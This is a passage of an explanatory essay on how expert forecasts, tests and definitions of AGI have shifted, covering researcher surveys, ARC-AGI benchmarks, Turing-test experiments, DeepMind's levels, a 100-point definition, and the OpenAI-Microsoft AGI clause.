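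### Four surveys with one definition

AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey of researchers three times, keeping the same definition of HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the rounds of summer 2022 and October 2023. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives its main results.

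| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The original report on the 2016 survey has 2138 for occupations, and Portfolio has 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey.)

The wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, and a weaker definition from AI Impacts cannot explain the fall. Nearly all of the change came after the summer of 2022. In the six years before that, the forecast date moved by one year, although BERT, GPT-3 and the first programs to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE all appeared in that time. The date then moved 13 years closer in about 15 months. ChatGPT came out during those months, but so did widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI, so respondents may have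 been reacting to more than the models' abilities. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but this probably made little difference, because researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest.

The form of the question affected the forecasts even more than those 15 months did. In 2023, respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put that point 17 years away, while those asked for the chance in particular years put it 34 years away. The 2047 figure combines both groups.

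The newest date, 2042, comes from the 10% of invited researchers who replied. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found researchers to invite. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then started to move earlier. In the 2024 survey it was still 56 years later than the date for HLMI, though by definition it should not be later at all. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected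 to be among the last to be automated, which could easily have led them to give a later date.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests pooling the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations and reporting a range. This gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A headline that gives only 2047 leaves out the answers about occupations.

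Grace and colleagues compared predictions for 18 narrower tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had become later. So by 2023 researchers expected machines to do everything 14 years sooner than researchers had expected in 2016, but to do most of these tasks later. Perhaps they had seen models do such tasks impressively but unreliably, and now required more before counting a task as done. The survey can't establish this, though. If people say "about ten years" of anything moderately hard, as Alexander suspects, the predicted dates will get later with every new survey even if nobody changes their standards.

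### Predicting what experts will say

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts called LEAP. At least one of its questions asks what the panel's members will say later, which avoids having to define an event. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say, by 2030, that AI most closely resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. After readers complained that the institute had misdescribed this result, it corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

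This differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was sure that progress would be rapid, but expected most colleagues to deny it, would also have given a low figure. The threshold depends partly on how panelists judge progress in 2030. If they become harder to impress, fewer will choose the rapid scenario, even if AI can do much of what that scenario describes.

LEAP's members also disagree about events that are easy to recognise and don't depend on what "AGI" means. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a few famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Another quarter gave it only 30%.

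The public was more optimistic than experts in 2018, but it no longer clearly is. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than LEAP's experts did in 71% of the forecasts. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

### Hinton and Hofstadter in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers Ford had interviewed, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so. He soon put the figure at 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. One of his reasons was that copies of the same model can learn separately and then pool what they have learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking. He did not say that GPT-4 was already smarter than people, and he showed no sign of having shortened his forecast by adopting a lower standard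 for intelligence.

Hofstadter's earlier view is better documented, because he wrote in January 2018 that machine understanding of language was extremely far away. In a podcast interview in mid-2023, he said that AI had reached one goal after another that he had thought out of reach, and that it was traumatic to watch some of his core beliefs collapse. He now feared that AI would far surpass people, perhaps soon.

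No program had written the witty, moving novel in rhymed verse that Douglas Hofstadter had said would earn his respect. In July 2023 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice. He thought it a poor imitation and found the prose hollow. This was consistent with his fear of the model's successors, because he was alarmed by how fast machines were improving, even though none had passed his test.

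### Two claims from 2023

In March 2023 a team at Microsoft Research, part of a company that was a major investor in OpenAI, published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on an early version of GPT-4. The team used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994, which includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. They tried to invent tasks that GPT-4 could not have memorised, such as drawing a unicorn in a language meant for diagrams. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be regarded as an early but incomplete version of AGI.

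The team called GPT-4 "incomplete" and acknowledged that it was bad at planning ahead and did not learn from experience. The definition they had chosen includes both abilities. Gary Marcus also objected to the evidence, because OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on, so nobody outside the company could check how new the supposedly new tasks were.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made a bolder claim that October in a *Noema* magazine article titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They emphasized the breadth of the new models, which could discuss almost any topic in many languages and take instructions for tasks nobody had specifically trained them to do, whereas earlier programs each did one thing. They expected people to look back on these models as the first real examples of AGI, much as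 people now see the 1945 machine ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations.

They included Claude among their examples. If they were right, the simple solution to Patel's puzzle of two months earlier is that his imagined verdict of 2018 was correct and he should have kept it.

The comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it looks. A general-purpose computer can in principle carry out any calculation given enough time and memory, so a faster ENIAC would have been the same kind of machine. Nobody had shown that a language model of 2023 could do any mental task given enough time. Yann LeCun has argued that such models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan, and that training them on more text will not supply these. He may turn out to be wrong about what more training can do, and models have since become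 much better at reasoning. But if he was right about the models of 2023, making them faster would not have supplied the abilities they lacked.

### Claims about what people used to think

In Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus and AGI*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote about the most capable model Anthropic released in early 2024. He thought that people who saw it five years earlier would have believed they had AGI, and that "in that sense we have AGI right now". He called this a historical definition and did not consider it the only one. He also thought that no intelligence is ever completely general, and doubted that Claude 3 Opus could dribble a basketball.

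Cowen's claim is nearly the same as Patel's remark, but Patel drew the opposite conclusion in 2023. Cowen cited no record from 2019, only his own judgement and a similar suggestion from someone on Twitter. The nearest dated standard is the Metaculus question of January 2020. Claude 3 Opus narrowly missed that question's condition on Winograd schemas and fell much further short of OpenAI's 2018 definition. Cowen could answer that he was describing how people would have reacted, and that their written criteria are irrelevant.

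In that case Cowen's definition has a different problem, which is that first reactions to a machine can be very generous. ELIZA would count as having understanding under a definition that relied on the impressions of its first audience. Even intelligent people can misjudge a kind of machine they have never used, though Cowen ended his post by mocking anyone who would dismiss the people of 2019 as easily impressed.

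In late 2025 a contributor to the forum LessWrong made a similar claim about an earlier date, arguing that people in 2010 would have recognised the current models as AGI and that the definition had changed just as the models arrived. The writer had used "AGI" for something that could play chess, talk about playing chess, get bored and change the subject. They considered being better than almost anyone at specialist work already a weak form of superintelligence. The chess example closely resembles Hofstadter's 1979 dialogue, so at least one person had described such a standard in print long before any machine could meet it.

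Other readers remembered the period differently. One looked through early sources and found several definitions of AGI. The clearest, a system that could learn to do any job a human could do, would still have excluded the models of 2025. A software developer wrote that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could do perhaps half of his job and was useless at the rest. He added that it could barely run a vending machine, but another reader replied that a second attempt at that experiment had gone much better.

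Gordon Worley's *AGI is Here* (2026) appeared in February, about two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 on the same day. Worley wrote that if someone had asked him in 2018 what AGI would be capable of, he would "probably" have named four abilities: thinking and reasoning in new ways, planning actions nobody had envisioned before, achieving goals (including ones it set itself along the way), and being "flexible enough to meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He thought the new models clearly had the first three. As for the fourth, he conceded that they could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but blamed this on the lack of suitable robots and software around them.

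Worley called the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning a system just general enough to deserve the name. He said people usually expect AGI to keep learning as it works and to have the full range of human senses, but he did not claim that the models met either expectation.

His list is more specific than anything Cowen or Patel gave, but it too is a reconstruction from eight years later. It also sets a low bar, because a system has only to "attempt" most tasks, so a model that tried everything and usually failed might qualify. Claude 2 could attempt many reading and writing tasks. Earlier models were surely worse on all four counts, as Worley wrote, but his criteria include no minimum level of performance. The line he drew in February 2026 seems to be based more on his daily experience of delegating programming work than on the list.

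Several readers made the same objection in different ways. One told him that he was using the models mostly for coding, which they did best, and that they were much less competent at other work. Another wanted a binary test that would class a system as narrow if it failed at even one computer task that a typical person can do. A third preferred to ask whether a model could replace a junior remote office worker. This reader thought it could not, because models still needed help after doing about 12 hours' worth of human work and learned little from one task to the next.

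Worley conceded in reply that the post was not a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI, and wrote that readers should treat it as the judgement of someone who had followed the subject for 25 years. He also wanted to alarm people, in the hope that they would support a pause in AI development. None of this makes him wrong, but Patel, Cowen, the LessWrong contributor and Worley all appealed to what they or others would once have thought, and none produced a statement of their own from the time.

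### The comparison with people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that "by reasonable standards" we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California San Diego, and *Nature* published their article as an invited comment in February 2026.

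They assumed that people have general intelligence and asked whether machines do comparable things. They set aside Cowen's view that no intelligence is general because it was too remote from most discussion of AI. An extract in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* gives some of their evidence. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. Language models had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils, and helped leading mathematicians prove theorems.

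This evidence shows abilities well beyond those Claude 2 had in 2023. It also means Turing's forecast for 2000 came true about 25 years late.

Chen and colleagues complained of sceptics who respond to every success by predicting failure just beyond what machines can currently do. The complaint is fair against someone who treated the Turing test as decisive until 2025 and then dropped it. It is not fair against Brooks, who in 2018 called for an end to the use of the test, or against anyone who has always asked whether a machine can do people's jobs.

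One published objection is that Chen and colleagues compare people and models only by their output, ignoring how each works. The critic thought this unfair because our idea of intelligence comes from people, and engineers built the models to predict text by known methods. On its own, the point about known methods is the old reaction that Turing complained about. The point about people is stronger, because we know from long experience what else someone who wins a mathematics medal can usually do, and we have no such experience of models.

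### GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than the company's documents when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. "Welcome to the AGI era," he told reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He thought that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief* reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but told users to decide for themselves. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the processors that most such models run on, also said AGI had arrived.

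OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI a very poorly defined term and at best "an irrelevant marketing term". The company's two leaders therefore gave the public rather different ideas of how much the word mattered.

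Brockman, like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, predicted what people would later think. He looked a couple of years ahead, whereas Patel had imagined what he himself would have said five years earlier. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a newsletter on education, compared Astra to the first smartphone, which marked the start of an era although it lacked much of what phones have now. He thought the same might be true of Astra, but he called it only "proto-AGI" because the public evidence did not show that it outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

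That phrase comes from the standard OpenAI set for itself in its 2018 Charter. Astra came closer to that standard than Claude 2 did, especially in autonomy. Given a goal, it could fill out forms, update records, build a website, or install and repair software largely by itself. Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and took about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a benchmark of automating multi-step workflows.

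These are large advances on Claude 2, but they do not show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work. No score on a set of office tasks measures how a system would do in a job over several months. Astra's defenders could fairly say that a person might also do badly on some of these benchmarks.

OpenAI's most striking result was Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisation that runs the test replied that this was not proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the complexity of the real world. Its reply is more credible because praising the result could have drawn attention to its own test, and because its president did call the model a meaningful step change.

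### Asking for a whole job

Some observers now define AGI mainly by the work it can do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already smart enough in one sense, because it can answer quantum physics questions that are harder than most office work. But he thinks it lacks initiative and a grasp of its own situation, and still gets confused and makes things up.

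Alexander also separates what AI could do from what firms will use it for. His "diffusion gap" is the time between AI being able to do 90% of these jobs and AI doing half of them, and he sees an even chance that it will last less than ten years. Someone who waits for the effects on employment before calling a system AGI could therefore agree with Alexander about the technology but date AGI ten years later than he does.

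Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. By AGI he meant an assistant that could work like an employee or an intern, and he thought the models of the time fell short partly because they could not remember what people told them. Amodei had said in 2023 that Claude felt like an intern in most areas, but he was thinking mainly of the quality of its answers, and an intern also needs to remember things from one day to the next.

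When Patel interviewed him again in early 2026, Amodei distinguished several stages of automating software engineering. He had predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and he said this had happened at Anthropic and some other places. But he called it "a very weak criterion". He considered AI writing all the code a further step, and AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up the computers, a step beyond that. He expected a 90% fall in demand for engineers to come later still, because they might move to higher-level work even if AI did all of today's tasks.

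This could look like moving the goalposts after a prediction came true, but Amodei said that he had meant only lines of code from the start, and that others had taken him to mean jobs. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years there would be what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", and he expected AI to handle software engineering from start to finish in one or two years. He was less sure about work whose quality is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

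Patel doubted that slow adoption explained why AI had not yet transformed work. He argued that a new AI worker should be easier to take on than a person, because it can read all of a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy one that has proved itself. Since firms nevertheless pay people more than $50 trillion a year, he inferred that the models still lacked abilities that people have. Amodei replied that even a tool that is easy to install has to get past lawyers and security rules in a large company, and that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year. Both could be partly right, but adoption alone cannot settle the matter, because missing abilities and slow purchasing can produce the same sales figures.

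In December 2025 Patel demanded 95% of knowledge work, which is probably more than he would have asked in 2018. It isn't clear that others who want to see AI do jobs have raised their standard. Many may have held it all along and had no reason to spell it out while machines were nowhere near meeting it.

By October 2026, some researchers thought AGI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, and that 22.3% of them held this view. AGI here meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. That definition is much easier to meet than HLMI, for which the larger survey of December 2024 gave 2042. With so few respondents, the true share among researchers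 could easily be several points higher or lower.

Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. But 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These groups overlap, so at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI would exist within five years or already did, and that it required a breakthrough. Most of them may have expected the breakthrough soon, but any of them who thought AGI had already arrived would have to identify a breakthrough that had already happened.

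## New tests and definitions of AGI since 2019

Disputes like this are hard to settle partly because researchers and companies keep publishing new tests and definitions of AGI. Several have appeared since 2019, some to replace tests that machines had already passed.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI researchers were measuring skill at particular tasks when they should have been measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The paper came out seven months before GPT-3. He wrote that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying endless training data, so the score is a poor guide to how the system would handle something its makers had not prepared it for.

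Without its technical terms, his definition comes to roughly this:

> intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the situations in the test differ from those the system has already met. If two programs start out knowing equally little about chess and reach the same rating, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain things, and there is no general way to calculate those lengths. The definition is therefore more useful for designing tests than for scoring a real system.

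Chollet also replied to McCorduck's complaint that critics dismiss every success in AI. He thought the complaint confused the intelligence of the researchers who worked out how to make a machine play chess with that of the program they produced. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, whereas a program's skill may have come from its programmers. He concluded that skill at a task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task itself is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

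Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills rules out bar exams and school essays as evidence, and he proposed it before any machine did well on them. The definition may be too strict, though. A language model that learns law, Python and sonnet-writing from one training process has acquired many skills, and that breadth seems to be some evidence of intelligence. Chollet could answer that the model needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its efficiency is still low.

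### One ARC puzzle

Chollet's paper introduced a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it correctly to a new grid within two attempts.

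In one puzzle from the public training set, every first grid is 3 squares by 3, with some squares black and the rest in a single colour, and every second grid is 9 by 9. Here is a new grid to solve, with `#` for a coloured square and `.` for a black one:

```
# . #
# . #
# # .
```

The solver might first notice that each 9 by 9 grid in the examples divides into nine blocks of 3 by 3. Some blocks are black all over, and the others are copies of the small grid. The copies turn out to be exactly where the small grid has coloured squares. So the rule is to replace every coloured square with a copy of the whole grid and every black square with a black block:

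```
# . #  . . .  # . #
# . #  . . .  # . #
# # .  . . .  # # .
```

# . #  . . .  # . #
# . #  . . .  # . #
# # .  . . .  # # .

# . #  # . #  . . .
# . #  # . #  . . .
# # .  # # .  . . .
```

The puzzles require no schooling. They are designed to draw only on what children typically grasp before the age of four, such as that objects hold together and can be counted. Because every puzzle has a different rule, learning one would not help much with the next.

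### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a public competition in 2020 solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, and GPT-3 solved none. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. The two people who tested the hidden puzzles had scored 97% and 98%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in 2026.

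ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the benchmark, released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. The new version kept the format but used more complex puzzles with rules that are harder to infer from the examples. Leading models scored below 5% at first. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in that year's competition reached 24%, and that Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% with extra software that made it check and revise its answers. In February 2026 Google announced 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

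Chollet and colleagues give a reason for moving to another new test. ARC Prize sends the puzzles to a model as grids of numbers and tells it nothing about ARC or colours, but Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is ARC's own colour code. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. The hidden puzzles remained secret, but they were similar enough to the public ones that a model could be unusually well prepared for them. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether any company had done this deliberately, or how many points it added to scores.

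ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

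ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, by which it means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still qualify. Few individuals would score 100%, so calling the test "easy for humans" is generous.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and used an OpenAI feature that condenses long conversations.

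OpenAI had argued for such a set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers say they were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on these games. The model's score tripled once it could retain its reasoning and condense its conversations.

The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and corrects a comparison that TNW had printed. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol was tested in the standard harness.

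The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies. But 99.9% is arguably a fairer measure of what Astra can do, because people playing these games also remember what they were thinking one move earlier. ARC Prize now publishes both, though it expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness.

ARC Prize also compared Astra's efficiency with that of about 500 members of the public. In the more favourable harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median counts only players who finished the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful ones. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win, and it reports that this was wrong.

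ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games, with their fixed rules and definite goals, cover only a small part of that. ARC Prize had already warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's result, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Is ARC Prize's stopping rule a fixed threshold?

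ARC Prize has a rule for when to stop making new tests. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". Under this rule, replacing a benchmark that machines have beaten does not change the standard, because the standard is whether anyone can still make such a task. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues concluded that people still could, and ARC-AGI-3 soon confirmed this.

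The point at which a system would satisfy this definition can move even though the wording is fixed. A single task that is easy for people and hard for machines is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. Showing that it has arrived would require knowing that no such task exists, and designers might fail to think of one only because they had run out of ideas. The definition does not specify how long they should try, how many people must find a task easy, or whether physical tasks count. If folding laundry counts, systems could fall short of AGI for as long as robots are clumsy.

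The rule also dates from the month when o3 did so well on ARC-AGI-1. Although the timing looks suspicious, the idea behind the rule is close to Chollet's 2019 request for tests that developers could not prepare for. Someone who accepted his paper in 2019 had no reason to treat one set of grid puzzles as the final test.

A more serious problem may arise with the next version. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Regular people find neither easy. A machine that failed such a test might be failing at something hardly any person can do, and the stopping rule would give no grounds for saying that AGI had not arrived.

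Machines are also approaching human scores on new tests sooner. They took five years to come near them on ARC-AGI-1 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines are getting harder to find, at least among those a computer can administer.

### The Turing test, finally run properly

In 2019 Chollet also called the Turing test a red herring, because it leaves the measuring to human judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have since run the test under much better conditions than those of the contests in earlier decades.

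In a 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen, each of several hundred judges chatted by text for five minutes with either a person or a machine, then said which it was. Judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a 1966 program included as a baseline, 22% of the time. If ELIZA had done as well as GPT-4, it would have meant that the judges were simply easy to fool.

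The 2025 experiment was closer to Turing's original game. Each judge held two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and had to decide which was the human. Judges would choose a machine indistinguishable from a person half the time. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with two groups, university students and people recruited online.

| System | Chosen as the human |
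|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture. Playing it doubled GPT-4.5's success rate but can hardly have made the model more intelligent. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, despite being vastly more capable. In an earlier study, some judges had decided that ELIZA was human because it seemed too bad to be a modern AI. Jones and Bergen say the Turing test measures how humanlike a system is, and measures intelligence only indirectly.

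The result changed few minds about AGI. Chen and colleagues used it as part of their argument that AGI had arrived, but a year and a half after the result came out, fewer than a quarter of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI existed, and by then they had much stronger models to judge by. Some specialists, including Brooks and Chollet, had dismissed the test years before. Laypeople who had always taken the Turing test as the standard have more reason than these specialists to feel that the standard has changed.

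### Google DeepMind's levels

In November 2023, the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" proposed assessing how far along a system is toward AGI instead of asking whether it is AGI. The paper rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Meredith Ringel Morris was the lead author, and Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI two decades earlier, was a co-author.

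| Level | Performance required | Narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
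| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at level 1, "Emerging AGI". They judged these chatbots competent at writing short essays and simple programs, but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Claude 2 fits this description well. Morris and colleagues thought level 2, which no system had reached, was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

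The scheme would have answered Patel's puzzle had it been available three months earlier. It separated generality from performance, which the term AGI had not done, so Claude 2 could be general and still perform poorly at most tasks. But the scheme called the chatbots "Emerging AGI", which let a reader conclude either that AGI had begun or that it was still to come. It also did not include tests for placing a system on a level. A company could hardly claim level 2 without first choosing which tasks counted, and "most" is as vague here as in OpenAI's Charter.

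OpenAI adopted its own five-level scale in 2024. Fortune (2024) compared it with DeepMind's and found little overlap. OpenAI's fourth level is AI that helps to invent things. Its fifth, which is not on DeepMind's list, is AI that does the work of an organisation. Fortune could not tell which of OpenAI's levels amounted to AGI.

### A score out of 100

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and more than two dozen co-authors published a numerical definition of AGI. Among them were Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who have often disagreed about AI. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided these abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each and set tests for each domain. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

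| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-4 scored close to full marks in general knowledge, which helps on a bar exam, but zero for reasoning about new problems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, a weakness that Karpathy and Brooks also stressed. A third of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from vision and hearing.

 

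Someone who thinks eyesight and hearing have little to do with intelligence could leave both domains out. GPT-4 would have 27 of the remaining 80 points (34%), and GPT-5 would have 47 (59%). The choice of domains therefore makes only a modest difference to these two totals.

Giving each ability equal weight is also a choice. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a system could score 90 and still be badly impaired, like a person with amnesia, if the missing 10 points were for long-term memory.

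"A Definition of AGI" takes its domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' leading account of human mental abilities, which is based on studies of which test results correlate in people. Nobody has shown that the same results correlate in machines, and a model could gain points by training on the kinds of problems used in a domain, without gaining the wider ability. Still, this definition has an advantage over "human level", because two people who disagree about GPT-5 can at least find out which domain they disagree about.

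### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The definition of AGI also affected who could use which technology under OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. OpenAI (2019) announced in July 2019 that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter.

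In the public announcement, Greg Brockman wrote that an AGI would master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and would master more fields than any one human. This definition demands more expertise than the Charter's, but it does not mention doing jobs. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in 2026. Unlike Patel, Cowen and Worley, he had written a description of AGI before the models existed.

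OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI. VentureBeat reported that the board then had six members, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to set the threshold low, which was against Microsoft's interest. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely.

A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial threshold for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a summary of a report by The Information, which said that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* covers the same report but describes the profit threshold as an addition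 to the requirement that systems outperform people at most valuable work.

Profit alone would be a very bad test of intelligence, since a company might earn $100 billion from a narrow product that many people wanted. As an extra condition, though, a profit requirement would protect Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, and accountants could check it more easily than anyone could check "most economically valuable work". It would also have delayed the declaration by years for reasons unrelated to the technology, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

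On 28 October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
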